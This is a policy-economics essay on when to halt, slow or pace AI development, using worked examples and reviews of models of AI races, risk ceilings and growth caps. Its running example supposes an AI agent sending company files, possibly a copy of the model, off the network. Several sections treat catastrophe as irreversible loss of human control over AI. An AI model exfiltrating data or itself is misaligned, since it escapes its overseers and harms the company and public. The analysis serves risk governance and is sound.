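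Narain and colleagues accepted the savings problem as a real exception but thought it a special case, probably unimportant in practice. In their simulations, the exception came from people's reluctance to shift consumption between periods, not from risk aversion as such. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches the same conclusion about that reluctance, and adds that the irreversibility effect will hold if information is worth more to someone in a more flexible position. The slowdown example does not meet this condition, because a company that has run more tasks has more reason to change course and so gains more from finding out whether they were harmful.

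The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because Gollier and colleagues ask when the effect is guaranteed, while Narain and colleagues ask whether it holds in typical problems. Neither group's work gives a regulator grounds to assume that the effect holds for a choice of degree without looking at how the harm builds up.

### Stopping and slowing down

A suspected AI breach can involve all-or-nothing choices or choices of degree. Publishing a model's weights and fully stopping a release are all-or-nothing, so the 1974 argument holds for them, and the disputes about prudence and savings don't affect it. A slowdown is a matter of degree, such as a cap on the number of customers, on computing power or on how many tasks an agent may run. If harm accumulates, expecting to know more soon may be a reason for a looser cap now and a much tighter one after bad news. There may still be a good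 case for a strict cap, but it would have to rest on the expected harm.

Expecting to learn also may not favour caution when an act can be undone at a cost. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, considers a resource that people can restore at a constant cost per unit, and finds no general irreversibility effect. Repair limits the loss from going ahead only if people find out that it is needed, so learning can make the activity safer to start. Giving an AI agent access to a customer's database may be such a case, if the company can pay to restore damaged records. Mäler also finds that planners who do not know whether a change is reversible should do less than if they were sure it was reversible, but at least as much as if they were sure it was irreversible.

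### When the evidence comes from the activity

The argument's other weak point is its assumption about where evidence comes from. Freeman (1984) and, independently, Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, objected that Arrow and Fisher had assumed learning by waiting. Graham-Tomasi agrees in his survey that learning by doing, as in drilling for oil, undermines the usual results about quasi-option value.

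Fisher and Hanemann conceded the logic but argued that learning by waiting is more common in conservation. A planned development may prompt research into what would be lost, but the information still comes from the research. They also asked how much development the learning requires. Freeman had assumed that even the smallest development would reveal everything. On that assumption, a planner who would otherwise preserve the whole area should develop only a token piece and wait for the results, so the argument gives little support for clearing the forest. If information builds up more gradually, the best amount to develop may lie between a token piece and the whole area. In the published version of their reply, they call the finding of a positive quasi-option value "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

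Graham-Tomasi adds that conservation often increases learning, which strengthens the case for waiting. A halt can also increase learning. If files keep leaving the company's network after engineers have switched the agent off, the engineers learn that something else is sending them.

Fisher and Hanemann's answer was probably right for forests, but it doesn't apply to AI companies, because some faults in an agent may appear only when it is doing real work for users. Some formal models of AI therefore include both learning by waiting and learning by doing.

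### What lost evidence does to the case for a halt

In the earlier example, the investigation caught 80% of real breaches whether or not the agent was running. Suppose instead that it catches 80% if the agent keeps running but only 50% during a halt, because engineers can no longer watch the agent at work. All the other figures stay the same. The company now loses an average of 4 through missed breaches when it halts, up from 1.6, so halting is worth 8.1 − 4 − 2 = 2.1 instead of 4.5. Continuing while investigating is still worth 6.5 − 6.4h, where h is the chance that a real breach causes harm before the evidence arrives. Halting is now better only if h exceeds about 0.69, up from 0.31.

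If s is the detection rate with the agent running and s′ the rate during a halt, the general condition becomes

p × s × L × h > c + p × (s − s′) × L

The new term on the right is the cost of the lost evidence. Here it is 2.4, more than the halt cost of 2.

| Detection rate during the halt | Value of halting | Halt is better if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 2.9 | 0.56 |
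| 50% | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 0.81 |

Below about 36%, halting is worth less than 1, and the company would do better to carry on and ignore the investigation. With the same 10% weekly chance of harm and the same halt cost as before, a halt is worthwhile at 50% detection only if the investigation lasts more than eleven weeks, compared with about three and a half weeks at 80%.

This problem affects the agent much more than the release planned for the following week, because the company can postpone a release without losing evidence. Even if detection fell to 50%, waiting would still be worth 2.1, compared with 1 for going ahead with an irreversible act.

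However, engineers can still gather evidence about an agent after switching it off. They have the logs from before the halt, and they can run a copy of the agent in an isolated environment, give it the same tasks and see whether it tries to send the same files. Each ten percentage points of detection they recover this way is worth 0.8 to the company. If tests on a copy raised the detection rate from 50% to 70% at a cost of 0.5, halting would be worth 3.2, and the threshold for h would fall from 0.69 to about 0.52.

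The strength of this reply depends on the fault. Logs are good evidence of what happened on a particular day, if the system was set up to record it, so they may be enough to show whether the files were a copy of the model. They are weaker evidence of what the agent will do next month. An isolated copy can help with that, but it works with simulated users and tools, and the fault may depend on something the simulation leaves out.

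The company could also follow Freeman's idea of token development and let the agent do a small share of its ordinary work under close watch. Suppose h is 0.5, so that continuing in full is worth 3.3 and a full halt, with detection at 50%, is worth 2.1. Assume that running a tenth of the usual tasks lowers h to 0.05 but leaves the company with nine-tenths of the halt cost. If that tenth is enough to keep detection at 80%, the limited run is worth about 4.4, more than either alternative. If evidence grows only in proportion to the number of tasks, detection rises to just 53% and the limited run is worth about 2.3, so the company should continue in full. Rare faults are likely to be closer to the second case, because an agent that misbehaves once in ten thousand tasks will show the fault a tenth as often when it does a tenth of the work.

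## When the halt is also irreversible

A company that loses evidence during a halt can still resume afterwards. The calculation changes more if the halt may leave it with nothing to resume. Economists encountered this problem in climate policy, where warming may be permanent and money spent preventing it may be unrecoverable.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) develops the theory of this tension between emitting less today, in case the damage proves permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves unnecessary. If society can recover what it spends on control, faster learning calls for lower emissions now, as Arrow and Fisher's argument would suggest. If some of that spending is sunk, or unrecoverable, faster learning can call for either higher or lower emissions.

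### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, uses the term "sunk benefit" for the lasting damage that early action prevents, and sets it against the sunk cost of acting. In his model, a pollutant builds up and slowly decays. The annual harm per ton changes unpredictably over time, so people know the current harm but not the future harm. At any moment the government can pay a single unrecoverable cost to end emissions permanently.

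In one example, ending emissions costs $2 billion, the pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the harm reaches $16 per ton per year. If the harm typically moves by about 20% a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32. At $20, acting would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion ($2.5 billion in benefits minus the $2 billion cost), but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait.

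Greater uncertainty always means longer delay in this model, because ending emissions commits the government permanently, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions. How long pollution lasts still matters a great deal. In a second version, where the uncertainty is about how the pollutant builds up, the government should act when the stock reaches about 13 million tons if 2% decays each year, but at under 7 million if none does. Pindyck accepts that treating the policy as completely irreversible may be extreme.

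A company cannot take back model weights once it has released them, but it can still release them after a delay, so the reasoning that favours delay in climate policy also favours delaying the release. An agent already in use is harder to classify, because running it for a month might do permanent harm and halting it for a month might ruin the business.

Fisher and Le (2014), in *Reflections on Climate Policy*, think climate models have exaggerated the sunk cost of energy investment. Several simulations, including one that Fisher had co-written, found that the irreversibility of investment outweighed that of warming. Fisher and Le object that these studies treat the two as alike, even though an energy investment ties up money for years or decades and warming lasts for centuries or millennia. They also object to modelling the investment as a single all-or-nothing decision, because governments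 and firms revise their mix of energy sources every few years. Money spent on a new coal plant is also as hard to recover as money spent on solar panels.

The length of a loss matters, but so does its size, and a large loss that lasts ten years can outweigh a small permanent one. According to Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the economic irreversibility is often the larger of the two. Sims includes political inflexibility in it, since a policy that nobody can repeal is as hard to undo as a power station. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find that the decision also depends on the type and amount of uncertainty, and that there is no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small.

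Whether irreversibility favors a halt therefore depends on how much each choice would destroy, how likely recovery is, and how much harm could happen before the evidence arrives. Policymakers can influence some of this through policy design. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, which simulates climate policy under uncertainty, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. An AI halt with a fixed end date has the same advantage over an open-ended one.

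### What an AI halt can destroy

Whether a company can regain a lead lost to a rival depends on the market. If customers can switch easily, a company that falls three months behind can win them back with a better product. It may never catch up if the rival has tied those customers into long contracts, or uses its stronger model to speed up its own research, a possibility studied in formal models of AI races. Much of the company's loss is sales that go to the rival instead, so the public loses only if the rival's system is worse or the rival is less careful. A regulator should therefore usually give a lost lead less weight than the company does.

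A halt of a few weeks only delays a training run, because the company can resume from a saved checkpoint. If the halt lasts longer, engineers may leave, the company may commit the computers to another project, and newer methods may make the half-trained model not worth finishing. The company could still train another model, but it would not recover the money spent on the first.

The value chips lose while idle can't be recovered, but the loss is limited and fairly easy to estimate. If a chip is useful for five years, a four-week halt wastes about 1.5% of its working life, and somewhat more of its value if chips generate the most revenue when new. A company that halts a single agent can often avoid this loss by using the chips for something else. A halt on all large training runs would leave fewer other uses for them.

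A halt only delays the benefit for most people who would have used the system, but a patient who dies during the halt loses it permanently, even if the project itself is unharmed. These losses grow with every week of the halt, and their size depends on what the system does. Halting a tool that drafts advertisements is unlikely to lead to any deaths, but halting one that finds tumours could. Past suspensions of vaccines give some idea of how to measure such losses.

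A halt can set a precedent that is formally reversible but may be very hard to reverse in practice. A company that halts voluntarily can decide differently next time, but a regulator who has ordered one halt on weak evidence may find it awkward to refuse the next, and a legislature may never repeal a rule it passed in a hurry. Precedents can also be useful, since a short halt that ended on schedule would probably make later halts easier to accept.

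Some of these losses, such as the wasted weeks of a chip's life, are permanent but leave the project intact. They are part of the cost of the halt. The risk that the company can never resume needs separate treatment, because being unable to resume would destroy the choice that the halt was meant to protect.

### The example when a halt can kill the project

Suppose a halt destroys the company's project for good with probability q, whether or not the breach is real. The other figures stay as they were in the first version of the example, with detection at 80% during the halt. If the project survives, the company reads the report and receives 6.5 on average. If it does not, the company receives nothing. It pays the halt cost of 2 in both cases, so halting is worth

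6.5(1 − q) − 2 = 4.5 − 6.5q

Continuing while investigating is still worth 6.5 − 6.4h, where h is the chance that a real breach does its harm before the evidence arrives. The halt is better when

6.4h > 2 + 6.5q

| Chance that the halt kills the project (q) | Value of halting | Halt is better if h exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 3.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 2.55 | 0.62 |
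| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Never |

A modest risk to the project can reverse the decision to halt. When h is 0.4, continuing is worth 3.94. A halt with no risk to the project is worth much more than that, but if q is 0.2, it is worth only 3.2, so the company should keep the agent running while it investigates.

If q is above about 0.68, halting can never beat continuing while investigating, even if every real breach does its harm before the report arrives. The practical limit is lower, at about 0.54, because the company can always carry on and ignore the report. That option is worth 1, and halting is worth less than 1 once q passes 0.54. The 0.54 limit also applies to the planned release of weights, where h is close to 1.

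In general, if W is the average value of being able to act on the report with the project intact, the condition becomes

p × s × L × h > c + q × W

where W = (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − s)L, which is 6.5 here. Without q, the gain from an innocent project (G) had no effect on the choice between halting and continuing under investigation. Now it does, because a more valuable project is a greater loss. If the gain were 20 instead of 10, a q of 0.2 would rule out the halt at any value of h, since halting would be worth 9.68 and carrying on regardless would be worth 10.

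The two option values also work against each other in this example. If the project dies, the company loses 6.5, of which 1 is the profit it would expect from carrying on regardless and 5.5 is quasi-option value. A halt with a q of 0.2 therefore has a quasi-option value of 4.4 instead of 5.5, because there is a one-in-five chance that no project will be left for the report to inform.

A halt can do lasting damage without ending the project. If the company permanently loses a fifth of its gains to a rival in the innocent cases, its average loss is 1.62, about the same as with a q of 0.25, and the halt is better only if h exceeds about 0.57. A regulator might reach a different answer from the same facts. If the project ends but rivals would supply half of its value to the public just as safely, the regulator should treat a q of 0.2 as if it were 0.1, which lowers the threshold from 0.52 to 0.41.

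Lost evidence makes the problem worse. If q is 0.2 and the investigation catches only 50% of real breaches during a halt, halting is worth 1.28 and h must exceed about 0.82. Once q passes about 0.27, such a halt is worth less than carrying on regardless.

Both h and q are likely to rise with the length of the investigation. Suppose again that a real breach has a 10% chance of causing its harm in each week that the agent runs, and that each week of a halt has a 3% chance of killing the project. If the halt cost stays at 2, a halt is worthwhile only for investigations that last about 7 to 25 weeks. The report will probably arrive before the harm does if the investigation is shorter, and the project is too likely to have ended before the report clears it if the investigation is longer. A halt cost that rose each week would narrow this range.

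The company can also spend money to reduce q, for instance by paying the project's engineers to stay or lending customers another product. Reducing q from 0.2 to 0.05 is worth 0.975, nearly half the halt cost. A regulator could reduce q by applying the same halt to close rivals so that nobody gains a lead from it, though the halt would then impose costs on several companies.

### If every loss is irreversible

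Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. By this standard, halting for three weeks and carrying on are both irreversible, so a company cannot choose between them on that basis alone.

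This is a good objection to the argument that a release must wait because it is irreversible, since the weeks the company loses by waiting are irreversible too. But the two losses are not equal. The oil is still in the ground after five years, and the owner can still decide whether to drill. Fisher and Hanemann treat irreversible damage as the extreme case of slow recovery, in which recovery takes forever or at least longer than anyone is planning for. On that scale, publishing weights is near the irreversible end, while a three-week delay to a product that then goes on sale is near the other. In the example, the halt cost of 2 includes the lost weeks, and q counts only the cases in which the company loses the choice itself.

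Sunstein also keeps the concept but separates two meanings: option value, in the economists' sense, and losses that are different in kind from what people might receive in exchange, such as the extinction of a species. The second meaning does not dictate a policy, but it affects how people should think about one. A death during a halt and a death caused by a faulty agent are both losses of this kind. Anyone using the example would have to put a price on both or weigh them separately, and the condition does not specify how to do either.

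### The case for waiting before regulating

Option value can also support waiting to regulate AI. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option. They can act now, or keep their authority in reserve until they know more about where problems arise. He argues that rushing to keep pace with a new technology risks locking in the wrong rules. He adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection law and powers to recall products.

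This argument is structurally sound, and the condition for a halt can test it. Regulating now replaces halting, waiting replaces continuing while investigating, and q becomes the chance that a rule outlives its justification. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* proposes that agencies consider how easily they could revoke a rule, how uncertain its costs and benefits are, and what they would gain by postponing it. The condition also requires an estimate of h, the chance that the harm comes during the wait.

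On the example's figures, Rinehart's conclusion is right about a permanent ban. If nobody would lift the ban even after the report cleared the agent, q is 1 and the ban is worth −2, so waiting is better whatever the value of h. If an order expires when the report arrives and the company can readily resume, q is close to zero and the order is worthwhile once h exceeds about 0.31. For a release of weights, h is close to 1, so an order to postpone is justified unless it has more than about a 54% chance of ending the project for good.

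A regulator that waits can also lose the option to act later, because published model weights cannot be recalled as cars can. Someone who wants to be able to regulate later therefore has a reason to support a power to postpone irreversible releases, even while opposing detailed rules about how companies build or use AI.

Rinehart replies to those who fear the worst risks that detection matters more than prevention. But better detection strengthens the case for an interim halt when harm tends to come quickly. In the example, if the investigation caught every real breach instead of 80%, the halt would be better once h exceeded 0.25, provided the halt did not endanger the project. Detection without a halt is enough only if someone can act on the warning before the harm is done.

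The option-value case against regulation is also weaker for rules that destroy little. A permanent requirement to keep records of what AI agents do would cost companies money every year, but it would rarely end a project, and it would help investigators find out what happened. Even if legislators never repealed it, they would have given up little by adopting it early. Rinehart's argument is strongest against broad rules that would be damaging if mistaken and hard to repeal, especially where the harm they are meant to prevent would develop slowly enough for regulators to see it coming.

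## Formal models of when to slow or stop AI

AI can reach millions of users within months and help build its own successor, two features that economists studying forests and emissions did not have to consider. Several recent models of AI include one or both. Researchers use them to study how fast companies should advance AI while its dangers are unclear, and whether rivals can hold back without a government forcing them to.

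### Proposals to pace AI

Some of this work responds to a political debate. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a given place.

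*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) summarises the group's four options. A government could temporarily stop companies from improving their strongest models and leave all their computing power to customers. It could set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could make companies do their AI research with nine-month-old models. Or it could cap the existential risk that each company creates, for example at 1% a month, and have outside assessors estimate that risk.

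On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) starts with Anthropic's unilateral commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training.

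Pacing differs from an interim halt because it needs no suspicion of a breach and would last much longer, but the case for it also depends on learning. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also has a commercial interest in the rules. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

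### A cap on growth that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a regulator should control a firm that is scaling up a new technology. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. In each period the firm chooses a level, which could represent how widely people use the technology or how powerful it is. A higher level does more good if the technology is good and more harm if it is bad. The firm can raise or hold the level but never lower it.

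The firm and the regulator learn by doing, as the level rises, and by waiting, as time passes. These two kinds of learning can interact. For example, a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been widely used for long enough, so neither a quick expansion nor a long wait at small scale would reveal it.

Earlier models each included only one kind of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo classify work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) as learning by waiting, and work by Joshua Gans (2025) as learning by doing. Their model includes both, so a halt stops learning by doing while learning by waiting continues.

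The firm may also know more than the regulator, and it is more willing than society to take risks because it captures a large share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm knows or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. In response, the regulator can impose any system of taxes, including taxes high enough to amount to a ban.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. It then caps the firm at that path, charges nothing below the cap, and updates the cap as evidence comes in. Whatever the firm knows, and however much harm it ignores, society does at least as well on average as it would under direct control. No other policy can guarantee more.

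The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than the value of the path the regulator would choose itself. The firm might know exactly what the regulator knows, and against such a firm no policy could do better than that path.

The harder part is to show that the cap achieves this value against every other firm. If the firm always grows to the cap, it follows the path the regulator would have chosen. If it stays below, it must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to keep its options open. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason that justifies staying below the cap for the firm also justifies it for society.

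For example, suppose that one more step of growth gains 10 if the technology is good and costs society 40 if it is bad, but the firm bears only 20 of that cost. Growth is worthwhile for society if the chance that the technology is bad is below 20%, and for the firm if it is below 33%. Whenever the firm chooses to hold back, holding back is also better for society. If the firm privately puts the chance at 25%, it grows up to the cap, which is bad for society. But the regulator's estimate already averages over everything the firm might know, so these cases don't lower the guarantee.

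Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will never want to abandon. Under other policies, the regulator might later learn something about the firm that makes the original rule seem like a mistake, or the firm might change its behavior now to get a better rule later. This property is useful for an interim halt because companies are more likely to accept one if they expect the regulator to lift it when the evidence improves.

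A halt is this kind of cap with growth set at zero. If bad news arrives when the firm is already at the cap, the regulator keeps the cap where it is and can raise it again if good news follows. But whatever the firm has already deployed stays in place, and if the technology is bad, it keeps doing harm in every period of the halt. The halt prevents only the extra harm from further growth.

When the model is applied to a suspected breach, its weakest part is the assumption that the level can never fall. That assumption fits published model weights well, but a company can switch off an agent that runs on its own computers. A regulator that could order such shutdowns would have reason to allow faster growth at first, and to demand more than a freeze after a serious warning. Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't calculate how bad the news must be to justify zero growth, so a regulator would have to work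 that out from its own estimates of the benefits, the harm and the speed of learning.

Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if society can also use the time to make the technology safer, by doing safety research or building institutions. But the value of that time then depends on how productive the research is, which is the unknown in Gan's model.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

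Gan considers a regulator that makes two promises about a leading AI company. The first is that the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will stay below a ceiling. The second is that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company. The company divides its growing computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research.

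Catastrophe can come from two sources. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in operation. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−K)

where K is the stock of safety knowledge. Increasing K by about 0.69 halves the hazard. Step hazard in any month is proportional to how fast capability is rising, so during a pause in development it is zero. State hazard continues, because the current model is still there.

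A slowdown, unlike a pause, doesn't remove step hazard even temporarily. The company makes the same advances over more months, so the total step hazard is the same and the total state hazard is higher. Slowing down therefore helps only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge. In one of Gan's simulations, where safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by a year raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

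Gan's numerical scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The deadline is 12 months later, at 30 months. The ceiling on risk is about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes nearly three months, and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months allowed. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit.

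Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in a year in the scenario, so the company can repeat the original path with an eighth of its computers, where it would have needed half. The rest can continue with safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. (The 75% assumes full productivity. At 69% the full-speed risk would be higher still, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit.)

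Under the plan, customers would get no AI services for the first 30 months. This would lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years, because later services are worth so much more. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of initial research would be enough to reach the same 8% risk, and the five-year loss would be 4.1%.

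These inputs are judgments, not measurements, as Gan says clearly. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the 12-month lead all come from the AI Futures Project. The assumed productivity of safety research also comes from the group, but indirectly. The group judged that a system of outside risk assessment could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and worked backwards to the productivity that would produce the same result. The scenario therefore can't serve as independent evidence that pauses work, because it assumes that one would. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk from advanced AI are much lower, at 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk leaves the productivity requirements unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling to match.

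The plan also relies on lessons from today's models to keep much stronger ones safe later. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the plan fails even at the assumed productivity. Pausing later, when researchers can study a stronger model, may then be better. If half the knowledge is lost and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause is just after the ninth month. This leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. No starting date meets the scenario's ceiling under these assumptions, so the result shows only how to minimize total risk.

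Gan models the rival as a fixed date, so it does not speed up when the leader pauses or slow down because it also fears a catastrophe. The scenario still gives a reason to take rivals seriously, because AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. A company three months behind on the same path would be only about halfway when the leader finished.

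### When a rival may act first

An option to wait is valuable only if it still exists later. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) studies a race between two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize and ends the game. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer equally.

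Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss to each player from a catastrophe, and π the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

Leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Following: −(1 − π)D

Both players bear the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with not leading. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how large D is.

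Suppose, for example, that V is 50, I is 10, D is 200 and π is 0.8. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Leading | Following |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe costs each player 200 | −10 | −40 |
| Catastrophe costs each player 400 | −50 | −80 |
| Cost of 200, and the leader is liable for a further 400 | −90 | −40 |
| Cost of 200, and the follower gets 45% of the prize | −28 | −22 |

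In the first case, each player expects to lose 10 by deploying, and both would be better off if neither did. But each expects to lose 40 if the other deploys first, so each wants to deploy first. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe doesn't change this, because deploying first is still better by 30. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5 to 62.5, and it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

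Rivalry removes the two benefits that waiting had in the forest example: avoiding the damage and keeping the choice open. A player who waits in Tan's race still faces the risk of catastrophe, because the rival's system can cause it, and has nothing left to decide once the rival has won. In terms of the earlier halt example, the chance of losing the project (q) is close to 1, and a halt prevents much less harm.

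Tan calculates that making the leader liable for 2D if the system proves unsafe would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together. With this liability, which is 400 in the example, nobody deploys until V reaches 112.5. A liability of D, or 200, would be enough to stop players from deploying at an expected loss to themselves, but 2D also makes the leader account for the harm to the other player.

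Tan concedes that nobody could post 2D as collateral when D is the cost of global ruin, and that nobody would be left to collect afterwards. Tan therefore proposes that a company deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The deposit can be smaller than the formula suggests because a company that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose it, whereas it would pay the liability only if the system proved unsafe. In the example, certain forfeiture of 80 has the same effect as a liability of 400. The deposit would still be impossibly large for an existential risk, but regulators could use the method for serious disasters that people would survive.

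Sharing the prize is another solution. In the example, players no longer race too early if the follower receives at least 44% of the benefits of a safe system. Tan thinks an agreement to share windfall profits could do this. The agreement would still have to hold once one side had won.

Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the possibility that both players wait, which is the outcome an interim halt needs. Tan says that the thresholds come from a static comparison of payoffs and that pricing the option to wait is left to future research. The model therefore explains why a race can continue despite a terrible shared risk, but it does not measure how much option value a rival destroys. Older work on research races found that rivals sometimes both wait. Tan cites a 2002 paper by Helen Weeds in which competitors delay together when there is enough uncertainty.

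Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about large risks, using a model in which two firms can slow down, pause and resume development at any time. Safety advances at a steady pace. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm could gain by changing its behavior alone. Firms that care only about profit then have reason to develop capability at the same pace as safety.

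A firm's own choice affects the risk here, so the risk doesn't cancel out. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, keeping pace with safety would raise them by 5%, and the risk from racing is constant. Both firms then do better by keeping pace if that risk is above 5% a year. Either could still be tempted to pull ahead, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium it would gain only a temporary lead, because its rival would race to catch up, and both would face a higher risk until safety caught up too.

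At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain but may not rule out racing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm that can hide its latest progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Tan is less optimistic about openness. If monitoring shows that a rival is far from success, the leader can take more time over safety. But if it shows that a rival is about to win, the player who is behind may rush out an unsafe system. The two accounts are consistent if openness helps most when no one is close to winning.

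Which model fits better depends on whether a company that holds back can expect its rivals to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several leading American companies supported Amodei's call, as one would expect if those companies were in the middle range and wanted to move from racing to pacing. But a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown in public. Tan's assumptions are more plausible near the end of a race for a single decisive prize, while Fudenberg and Koh's are more plausible when companies release new models every few months and can see one another's releases.

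### A short halt on suspicion

None of these models includes a warning sign that an investigation could confirm or dismiss within weeks. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap could stop rising after bad news and resume after good news, but they do not work through such a case. Gan's regulator sets its rules in advance, and the uncertainty is about how well safety research works. Tan's players decide only when to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause for any length of time, but they already know the risk and have nothing to investigate.

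Gan's formula for the value of a short pause comes closest. For each month of pause, the total hazard falls by about

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model for another month. The formula assumes that the company later resumes at the same pace as before. At the start of Gan's scenario, the effect of a one-month pause on the 75% risk of catastrophe depends on what the company does with the month:

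| Use of the month | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Computers from capability research switch to safety research | 68% |
| All computers serve customers | 74% |
| Nobody learns anything | Slightly above 75% |

When all the computers serve customers, the company still learns a little by watching its models in use. The gap between the first two rows supports the earlier point that a halt needs an investigation. Engineers may also learn more than usual from a month of study when they suspect a breach, because they have a specific fault to look for and may be able to keep it out of later models.

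After about month 17 of the 18, even a pause devoted to safety research raises the total risk, because the current model stays in operation and is already very dangerous, and there is little hazard left to prevent. If the company could switch the model off and keep the weights secure, w would be close to zero and a pause would never raise the risk. A regulator that responds to a suspected breach by stopping only the training of the next model may therefore leave the larger danger in place. In the earlier example, the suspicion was about the agent already in use.

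Tan's model gives a company more reason to hold back after a suspected breach than in a general race. In a general race, the risk cancels out because both players' systems are equally likely to be unsafe, but a warning sign in one company's logs is mainly evidence about that company's system. Suppose the warning lowers the chance that its own system is safe from 0.8 to 0.5, while the rival's stays at 0.8. With the other figures unchanged, leading is now worth −85 and following −40, so the company should hold back even though its rival may win.

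The opposite happens if each company believes its own system is the safer one. Tan shows that a more severe potential catastrophe then makes both hurry to keep the other from deploying first. And if the warning reveals a fault in a method that both companies use, each system has a 0.5 chance of being safe. Leading is then worth −85 and following −100, so the race continues. Investigators should therefore find out early whether the fault is specific to one company. If it is shared, a halt at one company would do little good unless its rivals halted too.

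How harmful a short halt would be also depends on how close the rivals are. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A four-week halt would use less than a tenth of that time. But the estimate compares countries, and companies within one country may be much closer together. If the suspected company is only six weeks ahead of a domestic competitor, it would lose most of its lead in a four-week halt.

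## Laboratory experiments on whether people wait when waiting pays

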